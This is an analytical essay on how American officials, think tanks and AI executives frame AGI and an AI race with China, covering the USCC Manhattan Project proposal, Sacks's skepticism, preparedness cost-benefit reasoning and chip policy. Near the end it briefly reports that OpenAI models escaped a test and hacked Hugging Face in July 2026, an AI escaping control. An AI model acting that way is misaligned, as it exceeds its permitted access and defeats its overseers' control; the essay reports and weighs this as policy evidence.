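Expert bodies have an authority that companies lack, because leaders expect them to have weighed the evidence. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, falls short of that expectation. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* reproduces the full wording. The commission asked Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for a "DX rating", a defence priority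 that would put the government first in line for chips, electrical transformers and other supplies the project needed. It defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and that outdoes the sharpest minds at every task. Those are different goals, and the second is closer to superintelligence.

The report offered almost no argument for the idea. Hyperdimensional found neither "AGI" nor "Manhattan Project" anywhere else in the report's roughly 800 pages, even though one chapter covers competition with China in AI. Hyperdimensional guessed that some commissioners wanted to test the public's reaction and had inserted the recommendation for that purpose. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, later gave an account that partly fits this guess. He told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues himself, because he thought the United States should expect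 China's progress to surprise it and should act before the intelligence agencies reported that China was ahead.

This precautionary argument doesn't require evidence that China is racing to AGI. It is hard to refute because no reassuring intelligence could count against it. It also leaves out the possibility that China wasn't racing and the American programme prompts it to start. When asked about loss of control, Kuiken said he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government, which assumes that whoever builds AGI will be able to control it.

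Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found nothing in the commission's report to support his claim. It compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

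The recommendation reached its intended readers. In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating it among lawmakers and administration officials, and at a House hearing that June, Ritchie Torres asked about a Manhattan Project for AI. Helberg later became an under secretary of state.

### An essay and a testimony

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an online essay of about 165 pages. He measured how fast computing power and algorithms had improved since 2019, projected the trend forward and judged AGI plausible by 2027. He predicted that automated researchers would then make a decade of progress in a year or less. A lead of even a few months could become decisive in war, he argued, and once China understood this, it would try to steal the technology or outbuild the United States. He concluded that the US government would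 have to take charge of AGI development, probably by 2027 or 2028.

There is stronger evidence that people in politics noticed the essay than that they acted on it. Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September 2024, but that does not show that her father read it. The commission's proposal appeared five months after the essay and resembles its conclusion. However, Kuiken did not mention Aschenbrenner when he explained the proposal to Axios, and Altman had already used the comparison with the Manhattan Project in 2017.

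Soon after publishing, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer puts its size at more than $1.5 billion. Critics can fairly say that he profits when others share his forecast, but the fund doesn't show that he was insincere, because someone who expected AGI by 2027 would also buy chip and power companies.

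RAND's best-known contribution was more cautious. In March 2025 Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, asked a Senate Armed Services subcommittee to imagine an AI company announcing a model equal to a million top programmers. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), set out five problems. AGI might give the first country to get it a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's defences. It might shift the military balance more gradually as armed forces adopted it. It might teach amateurs to make dangerous weapons, or act outside anyone's control. The pursuit of AGI might also cause a war.

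Mitre's testimony gave senators reasons both for and against hurrying. He described each problem as a possibility, and his advice was more modest than the commission's. He wanted officials to understand the technology, experiment with military uses, and plan for loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

How much the senators took from this is unclear. RAND's influence is easier to see in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which credits a RAND draft for its "entente strategy". Under this plan, a group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, deny rivals the chips to do the same, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. RAND thus persuaded the head of an AI company, who was by then pressing Washington to tighten export controls.

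### Shared visions of the future

Personal meetings can't fully explain why so many governments talk about AI in the same way. Scholars of science and technology often turn to Sheila Jasanoff's idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary". This is a society's shared picture of a desirable future, reached through science and technology, which it builds into its institutions and acts out in public. The American image of the Moon landing is a familiar example. Proposals that fit an established picture sound like common sense and need far less explaining than those that don't.

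*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises a 2022 study in which Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They usually described it as revolutionary, placed it in a long history of technical progress, and said that society needed it. None of them could say what AI would do, but they treated this uncertainty as a reason for the state to take the lead rather than wait. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments then find it hard to abandon their promises about AI, because they need returns on their investments and people expect what they were promised.

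The four countries described different political and economic futures, but the similarity matters more here because American lobbyists did not write China's or France's strategy. Either governments borrow from one another or they have their own reasons for thinking this way, such as wanting to look decisive about something nobody understands.

However, a study of documents can't show that the vision caused the spending. Scholars can also overstate how widely people share the sense of inevitability. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears extinction, from Andreessen, and from DAIR, a research institute concerned with present harms. They argue that all three treat AI's path as fixed. But MIRI calls for a worldwide halt in its text, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves report that DAIR thinks communities can refuse AI altogether.

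*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of how AGI keeps its influence over investors and governments. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague later date, so nobody can check it in the meantime, whereas ordinary hype is short-lived because the product arrives and people can judge it. The lack of clear facts about AGI leaves room for stories about what it will be, the stories attract money and attention, and the money makes AGI look more likely. Venture capital suits this cycle because it profits from betting on things that don't exist yet.

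The theory explains why a failed prediction seldom ends enthusiasm for AGI, but it is less convincing on whether the promises are empty. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction, meaning an imagined technology that shapes decisions before it exists. That description would also have fit the atomic bomb in 1940, five years before it was built. Many of the promises also come with dates by which they can be checked, such as the end of 2027 for Aschenbrenner's forecast.

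In March 2025, Salvaggio complained in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* that policymakers were listening to companies and ignoring scientists. He cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This result supports his title only loosely, because the question was about one method and not about when AGI might arrive. His advice to be suspicious of companies' forecasts was reasonable, though those forecasts did well in Todd's comparison.

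### Did the industry sell Washington a race?

The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in a text included in a House hearing record that the loudest advocates of the race were technology companies and the defence establishment. It says that talk of the race built support for AI in both parties and helped defeat calls for regulation. There is strong evidence that companies stood to gain from this argument. They cited China when asking for specific favours, some of them got large contracts, and Andreessen openly described how well the argument worked.

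A company's interest in a claim is a good reason to check the claim and to give the company's word little weight, but it doesn't make the claim true or false.

Officials also had reasons of their own. China's 2017 plan was public, so American defence officials did not need lobbyists to tell them about it. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, called on technology companies to work with the military on AI because of China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* that AI is already changing how countries fight wars and that America needs a "decisive lead". An article on the website Personal Learnings suggests that China hawks adopted AI as the latest way to tell a story they had told for years. If so, some of the persuasion went from policymakers to technology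 companies.

American officials feared losing an AI race before any of today's AI companies existed. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it worried that Japan would dominate the field. The AI Now Institute cites the programme as a warning because it failed to meet its own goals. The episode is also evidence that American officials can come to believe in such a race without Silicon Valley's current leaders persuading them.

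If company heads had planted the belief in a race, they might have been expected to have some success in weakening it. Events in September 2026 provided a rough test. Amodei said on 11 September that AI companies had to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two days later Trump told reporters he wanted to keep America's lead over China and that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) says he and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving, as critics had long described the race. Executives had failed to get their way before. In April, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* noted that attempts to stop states from regulating AI had repeatedly failed, even with allies in the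 White House.

The refusal doesn't rule out industry influence, because a president can keep a belief after the companies that promoted it no longer have an interest in it, especially after building policies and speeches around it. But the refusal suggests that leaders accept what suits them from the companies and ignore the rest.

The charge is most convincing when applied only to the finish-line race. Officials could see for themselves that China wanted to lead in AI, but the idea that AGI was near and would decide the contest came from a small circle of AI researchers, company heads, and think tanks and foundations close to them. Transformer describes it spreading through Biden's administration after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Many in that circle plainly believed it, and some had worried about AGI long before there was money in it. But when the commission put the idea at the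 top of its recommendations, it did not try to show anywhere in its 793-page report that China was racing for AGI.

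## Doubt about AGI and the policies it supports

Many people in Washington never accepted that AGI was near, and in August 2025 the president's AI adviser argued at length that it wasn't. Doubt about AGI can mean at least four things: that AGI is impossible, that it is far off, that it is too vague to plan around, or that attention to it distracts from present problems. These doubts support different policies. A government that thinks AGI is impossible has nothing to prepare for, while one that thinks it is far off still has to decide when to start preparing. Someone who finds the idea too vague can still want rules about specific dangerous abilities, and someone who calls it a distraction may want AI companies regulated more than they are now.

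### Who holds which doubt

It is hard to find a senior American official who has said that AGI can never exist. The idea is more common among scientists, who usually raise it as a possibility. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025) write that Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, has questioned whether anyone will ever create AGI. Horowitz, a deputy assistant secretary of defence under President Biden, goes almost as far himself. He and Kahn expect AI to advance step by step "for now, and possibly forever".

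Doubts about AGI within the Trump administration were usually about timing. After OpenAI released GPT-5 to widespread disappointment in August 2025, both David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan said events had disproved forecasts of a rapid leap to AGI.

The complaint that AGI is too vague comes mostly from researchers and think tanks. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in May 2025 that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold. Some of the best evidence for this comes from people who take AGI seriously. Salvaggio describes a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI. They began with AI that could do "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", only better, but ended with systems that can replace people in "cognitively demanding jobs", a description that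 also fits a pocket calculator. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested testing whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

People who call AGI a distraction disagree about what it distracts from. Krishnan used the word while promoting American AI. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI, according to Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. On the left, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that talk of apocalypse or redemption draws public attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Salvaggio adds that faith in AGI can become an excuse for delay, as when people use more energy now in the hope that AGI will later solve climate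 change.

### Sacks's argument

Sacks published his case on X on 9 August 2025, two days after GPT-5's release. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) put its length at 600 words, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted it with approval.

According to Sacks, his opponents' "Doomer narratives" predicted that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He made three observations that did not fit this prediction. The leading models had similar benchmark scores. Companies kept overtaking one another, which he said should not be possible during a rapid take-off. And models were specialising in areas such as coding or mathematics, so none was becoming all-knowing.

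He called this situation "Goldilocks", and gave several reasons to welcome it:

- Five major American companies were competing to build frontier models, which would help America win the AI race.
- No single organisation held all the power. The dystopia Sacks thought most likely was a marriage of corporate and state power, used for censorship and control.
- Open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost.
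- Start-ups could build specialised products on top of the big general models, so one superintelligence would not capture all the value.
- People still had essential work to do. AI models were "at zero" in setting their own objectives, and they needed context, heavy prompting and repeated checking. Predictions of mass job losses were therefore "as overhyped as AGI itself".

Sacks also hedged, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might yet shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended.

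His observations are good evidence that no model was already pulling far ahead of the rest, but much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. People who expect a take-off generally expect it to begin once AI does most AI research, which it was not doing in August 2025, so they too would have predicted close competition at that stage. Similar scores do not show how fast the companies are improving, and five companies could reach AGI within months of each other.

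That October, Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an attempt to win rules that only Anthropic could easily afford to follow. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Clark was sincere and that the two men disagreed about the technology. Sacks saw gradual improvement in a competitive market, while Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself and wrote that companies were growing "extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand". Market conditions in 2025 were not enough to determine who was right about how AI would develop.

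### What doubters in government wanted

If no country is close to reaching AGI, the United States has a stronger case for selling its technology rather than keeping it to itself. Krishnan argued along these lines in September 2025. According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he defined the race as a contest over the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications, and wanted most of the world to use the American one. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, promoted exports and adoption without mentioning AGI.

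Sacks also used his doubts to oppose new rules. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race (Fortune, 2026). After leaving his White House post, he called AI "the new climate change", meaning a supposedly imminent catastrophe used to justify government intervention on "very little evidence" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He added that he was open to evidence of a real problem.

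In August 2026, David Sacks attacked the idea of a federal AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China imposed no such constraints. Jeremy Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said his company's proposals usually exempted smaller competitors or applied only to the most advanced models.

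By then Sacks had changed how he described the technology. He told Fox Business that Mythos, an Anthropic model, was "at the level of a cyber weapon". A year before the August dispute, he had argued that fears of AI were overblown because it had turned out less powerful than predicted. During the dispute, he treated its power as a reason to keep it out of the hands of a regulator and a few companies, writing that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Even so, in September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

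His opposition to regulation thus outlasted one of the main reasons he gave for it. Doubt about AGI may have made that position easier to defend, but his fear of concentrated power, which he had already expressed in the 2025 post, seems to have mattered more.

Krishnan's later views are less clear. According to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026), he announced in June 2026 that he would leave the White House at the end of the month and gave no reason. His departure is therefore not evidence that he had changed his mind. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person carrying on Sacks's and Krishnan's approach.

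Doubt can also lead officials not to write contingency plans, but this effect is difficult to trace. In April 2026 Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, warned that the country was not ready for Anthropic's Mythos (Walden (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI can hack nearly anything and we aren’t ready*). Old computer systems and tight budgets could explain this lack of readiness just as well as doubt about AGI. Her warning does show that a government can be unprepared for an AI system that is not AGI.

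### The best case for setting AGI aside

Horowitz and Kahn make a stronger argument than Sacks because theirs doesn't depend on how close the leading companies are. They first argue that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the finish line is, and a policy built around reaching it first is "inherently dubious".

They also argue that the technology is not close to AGI. In their view, the most advanced language models of 2025 still had many of the weaknesses of those of 2022: they reasoned shallowly, did poorly on unfamiliar problems, had no long-term memory, could not keep learning, and often made things up. They saw GPT-5 as a normal advance. They also noted that AGI's promoters were becoming less enthusiastic. Sam Altman had written in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying that the term was not useful, as Goldman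 (2025) also reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*.

Horowitz and Kahn's most important argument is about diffusion. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes did not have power outlets until many years later. Nikolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but Ford, an American company, was the first to dominate the car market, through better production methods. The inventor's country did not shut everyone else out in either case. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that the United States could build the world's best models and still fall behind countries that make better use of AI.

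They therefore want the government to train its employees to use AI and to teach them about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. They also want agencies to modernise their data and computers, and think Washington should probably spend billions of dollars on procurement over a few years, especially for the Pentagon. Another recommendation is more support for the National AI Research Resource, which would give university researchers computing power they cannot afford. They argue that adoption needs this help because most AI projects fail, and cite industry surveys in which 88% of pilot projects never reached everyday use.

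CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It welcomes the Action Plan's omission of AGI, a term it calls arbitrary and irrelevant to the main questions of national AI policy. It argues that talk of imminent AGI frightens students, parents and teachers into rushing to adopt AI products, which brings AI companies more users, data and revenue. The article says the country lacks thoughtful, evidence-based strategies for deploying AI.

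The advice on adoption is sensible whether or not AGI is near. A government whose staff understand AI will get more from ordinary systems and will notice sooner if a much more capable one appears. But the history of electricity and cars is a better guide to AI's benefits than to its dangers. The benefits usually depend on millions of people changing how they work, whereas a single system in one laboratory might cause a serious accident, and one attacker can carry out a cyberattack.

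Horowitz and Kahn object to pursuing AGI at the expense of adoption. They write that none of their proposals means abandoning thought about AGI, and they accept that some, such as investment in research and electricity, would bring more advanced AI sooner. Anyone who cites the essay as a reason to do no contingency planning goes further than they do.

### From "unlikely soon" to "do not prepare"

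Many people prepare for events they think unlikely, as governments do for floods and epidemics. Whether preparing makes sense depends on how likely the event is, how large the loss would be and how much the preparations would help.

Suppose a government could spend $10 billion preparing for an AI disaster that would cost the country $2 trillion. The preparations wouldn't prevent the disaster but would cut the loss by a tenth, or $200 billion. The expected saving is the chance of the disaster multiplied by $200 billion, so the preparations break even when that chance is 10 ÷ 200, or 5%.

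| Chance of the disaster | Expected saving | Saving minus the $10 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 billion | –$8 billion |
| 5% | $10 billion | 0 |
| 10% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 20% | $40 billion | $30 billion |

An official who gives the disaster a 10% chance considers it very unlikely, but he should still pay for the preparations. Refusing would be justified only if he thought the chance was below 5%, which is a much stronger claim than "not soon".

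These percentages are chances of the disaster, not of AGI. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in the relevant period, and a 25% chance of causing the disaster if it does, the chance of disaster is 5% and the preparations just break even. A sceptic can therefore reject the preparations by doubting either that AGI is near or that it would be dangerous.

Some sceptics of early AGI still give it a fairly high probability. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that, before 2029, a burst of self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, put the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that this difference didn't matter much for policy and that society needed a plan either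 way.

An article in Lawfare that doubts AGI will arrive by 2027 argues that even a delay changes what governments should do. It says a decade is long enough to train specialists and build institutions, if somebody starts. In December 2025, about four months after publishing the argument against obsessing over AGI, CNAS published *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence*. The paper agreed that nobody could define AGI or knew whether it was possible, but said that this uncertainty "does not absolve policymakers" from taking precautions against the worst outcomes.

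The figures in the break-even calculation are all invented, and changing them changes the answer. If the preparations cut the loss by only a fiftieth, the break-even chance rises to 25%. If the loss is $20 trillion instead of $2 trillion, the break-even chance falls to 0.5%, and someone who treats human extinction as an infinite loss can justify spending any amount on any precaution that might help. Real estimates often have little more evidence behind them. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) reports that when an Anthropic researcher put the odds of extinction this decade above 10%, the writer Denise Hearn suggested that he had made the number up. Her complaint is fair, since there are no past AGIs from which to calculate the odds. But it applies equally to a confident estimate of 1%, and a government that declines to prepare is acting as if the chance were low, even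 if nobody has written down a number.

Breaking even shows only that the preparations are no worse than leaving $10 billion unspent, and the money has other uses. If spending it on repairs to old government computer systems would bring $30 billion in benefits, the chance of the disaster would have to exceed 15% for the AI preparations to be the better choice. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models away from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading the systems those actors would attack. Stronger cyber defences would help against human hackers even if no AI disaster occurred, so they are among the easiest preparations to justify to a sceptic.

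Some preparations could themselves do harm. The Stimson Center fears that export controls and restricted releases will concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, a worry close to Sacks's. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that people who warned that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. In the example above, if the preparations would cause an expected $10 billion of damage, their total cost doubles and the break-even chance rises to 10%. The risk of such harm is a serious objection to a crash programme to build AGI first, but a much weaker one to an emergency plan or a team that studies AI incidents.

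### Which doubts have lasted

The best-known evidence for doubt in 2025 was the survey that Salvaggio cited, in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran it for a panel on the future of the field. In the same survey, 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly.

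The 76% may still prove right, because companies have changed their methods as well as scaling, for example by training models to reason at length before they answer. A researcher could have expected scaling to fail and still expected AGI within ten years. The survey was therefore never strong evidence for officials' claims that AGI was far off.

Events since then have weakened their position further. The best AI agents now often finish day-long software jobs, so "shallow reasoning" is no longer a fair general description of them. After its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and some of its largest training runs for longer, Jeremy Kahn reports. Because such a pause costs money, it is better evidence of concern than an executive's speech.

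The July incident also undermines Sacks's reassurance that people set AI's objectives. He was right that they do, but a system pursuing those objectives can choose steps that nobody approved. His prediction that competition would continue has held up better, as no company had pulled far ahead of the others by December 2026.

AI still had clear limits in August 2026. Researchers from several universities gave AI models 70 new text-based games, and the models had to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. At least one person had solved every game on the first attempt. Claude Opus 5, the best of the models, solved all the easiest games but only 20% of the hardest, and the other models solved fewer than 5% of the hardest. The results suggest that AI fell short of human ability in an important kind of learning, though newer models may do better, and one person's success doesn't show that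 most people would succeed.

It is still reasonable, then, to think that AGI is ten or fifteen years away, as Erdil roughly does. Krishnan's claim that events had "effectively proven wrong" the idea of imminent AGI is much harder to defend, because it relied heavily on one disappointing release. The view that AGI is impossible has also become less plausible as AI does more of what people do, though no achievement short of AGI can refute it.

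The objection that the term AGI is too vague has held up best. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found definitions of AGI "all over the map", and they have not converged since. If a law took effect when AGI arrived, courts and companies would be left arguing over whether it had arrived. But a law can name specific dangers instead, as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does with loss of control.

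The complaint that AGI distracts from present harms is partly about priorities, so no benchmark can settle it. Lennard can reasonably want more attention for data centres and AI weapons however capable AI becomes. But people who make this complaint usually contrast present harms with imaginary ones, and in July 2026 an AI system did escape human control. In a piece published by the think tank CNAS, its researchers Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan called the episode a "warning shot" that Washington must not ignore. A year earlier, CNAS had told policymakers to stop obsessing over AGI.

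## Belief in an AI race and the policies it supports

David Sacks doubted that AGI was near, but he still wanted America to win the AI race. Much of the Trump administration's early AI policy combined those two views, because officials can argue for racing without mentioning AGI. The argument usually goes like this:

1. A rival, nearly always China, is close behind.
2. The country that leads in AI gains lasting power over the others.
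3. Delay is therefore dangerous.
4. So whatever slows American companies must give way.

China's DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Trump took office and revoked President Biden's AI order. According to Transformer, Sacks said R1 showed that "the race was very competitive" and that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

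Besides the four steps, his conclusion requires that the order actually slowed American companies, that the delay was large compared with their lead, and that whatever the order protected was worth less than the time lost. R1 was good evidence that China was close, but it was weak evidence against the order, because American companies still led after the order had been in force for nearly 15 months.

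A law's effect on the American lead depends heavily on how long it delays companies. Suppose a law required a month of testing before each new model's release. A company could train its next model while officials tested the last one, so its whole release schedule would slip by one month in total, not by another month with each model. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former adviser to President Obama, said that estimates of the American lead ranged from three months to 18. The month of testing would therefore reduce the lead in released products by between an eighteenth and a third, and might not reduce the lead in research at all. A law that stopped companies from training models would reduce the lead far more.

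Trump has also treated America's lead as a reason not to regulate, though he describes that lead as wide. In spring 2026 he postponed signing an order on AI, saying that America was ahead of everybody and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026). If a narrow lead and a wide one are both reasons not to regulate, the size of the lead has little effect on the conclusion. But Trump's belief in the race did not stop him from signing a similar order less than two weeks later. It asked companies to share advanced models with the government voluntarily before release.

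Each policy that officials defend by pointing to the race depends on different assumptions:

| Policy | What must be true for the race to justify it |
|---|---|
| Blocking AI safety rules and state AI laws | The rules cost companies a large part of their lead, and China's companies face no similar burden |
| Faster permits for data centres and power plants | More computing power extends the lead, and permits are what hold it up |
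| Rapid military adoption | Rival armed forces will use AI well; AGI isn't necessary |
| Denying China advanced chips | China is short of computing power and can't soon make or rent enough of it |
| Selling China advanced chips | Buyers stay dependent, and what they build in the meantime isn't decisive |
| A crash programme to reach AGI first | The race has a finish line, and the winner can control what it builds |

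Washington had not adopted the crash programme by January 2025, when *The Manhattan Trap* judged that the idea of racing to superintelligence was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. The dominant view was still that America should keep a general technological advantage over China.

### Vance in Paris and the AI Action Plan

Vice President J. D. Vance presented the new administration's position at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. His best-known line, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), was "The AI future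 is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

Vance was talking about ordinary competition. He told the summit that AI would "never replace human beings", which is hard to reconcile with expecting AGI. Some of his arguments against regulation would apply even if China had no AI industry. He said that restrictions would unfairly benefit established companies and that European privacy law burdened small firms with endless compliance costs. He also wanted some restrictions. According to American Bazaar, he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft by authoritarian governments.

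The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), titled "Winning the Race", turned these themes into instructions for federal agencies. It asked the government's budget office to work with agencies that fund AI projects so that they would consider each state's AI rules and limit funding where the rules might make that funding less effective. It asked the communications regulator to check whether state AI laws interfered with its own powers. It also ordered a review of the consumer protection cases that the Federal Trade Commission had opened under Biden, in case they placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The plan said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but didn't define "prudent".

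In December 2025 Trump signed an order that further weakened state AI laws, on the grounds that global dominance required companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as Bove (2026) reports in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. The following month, Sacks warned at Davos that America could lose the race if states had "1,200 different AI laws". He didn't estimate how much any of these laws would slow companies down, and their number doesn't show this, because one badly written law might do more damage than a thousand narrow ones. Chinese companies also face rules, some of them stricter than America's.

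Parts of the plan weaken the case against rules. It says that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is often slow adoption, especially in large organisations, which it attributes partly to complex regulation, but also to distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". If hospitals hesitate to buy AI because there are no clear safety standards, some rules would speed up its use. The plan also calls for research into controlling AI, more testing of advanced models and investment in biosecurity, so the people who wrote it did not see every safety measure as a handicap.

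The race is a better argument for building data centres and power plants. The plan promised to reject "radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape", and summed up its approach as "Build, Baby, Build!" Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, has said that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". There is good evidence that delays in this kind of construction are slowing American companies. Edelman told Brookings that new power supplies in the United States take a very long time to reach the grid, while China has more spare capacity and is adding more. He blamed permits for much of the gap between the data centres that companies announce and those they finish, though financing also played a part.

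However, the race argument doesn't establish how much a community should put up with from data centres. Edelman described data centres running on natural gas and polluting the surrounding area. Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on building them, and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, wants more limits. Someone can agree that America needs more computing power than China and still object to where the data centres are built and who pays for them.

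The plan asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare regularly how well the United States and its rivals were adopting AI, and to adjust their own efforts accordingly. If an honest comparison showed that a rival's forces were struggling to use AI, the United States would have less reason to rush unreliable systems into service.

### What officials want a lead for

In late June 2026 three prominent Republicans defended America's lead, each for a different reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. He said that China was willing to talk about AI only because America was in front, "so we have to stay ahead". He saw the lead as a bargaining advantage, so his argument supported negotiating with Beijing as well as outpacing it. In an earlier post quoted by Transformer, he presented safety as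 a reason to race, writing that the "real threat to AI safety" was another country setting the global standard.

Two days after Bessent's speech, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana called AI "a moral race" at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared AI to the spider that gave Spider-Man his powers, with America as the superhero and China as the supervillain. This is an argument about who deserves power, and it provides no evidence about how close the race is or whether a lead would last.

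Mast also made a more specific argument, about an AI model that can find security flaws in software. If America has the model six days before China, he said, it can spend those days fixing its own systems, but if China has it first, China can spend them attacking. This is a good argument that even a small lead can matter. It doesn't require AGI or a permanent advantage, only a model that is unusually good at hacking.

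After finding a flaw, someone still has to write the repair and install it in every affected hospital, bank and power company, which can take much longer than six days. Mast's argument is therefore also a reason to spend money on repairs and, once the country has built a new model first, to delay its public release so that defenders can use it before the public can.

### Why the same belief leads to opposite chip policies

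Companies use advanced chips to train and run AI models, so a company with more chips can train larger models, try more experiments and serve more customers. America's lead over China is clearest in computing power. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 that American companies controlled roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. Anyone who believes the two countries are in a race has a reason to preserve that gap by not selling China advanced chips.

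Sacks drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China more reason to make its own. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, quote his test of victory: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." On this view, every chip Nvidia sells in China helps fund American research and keeps Chinese programmers working with American tools.

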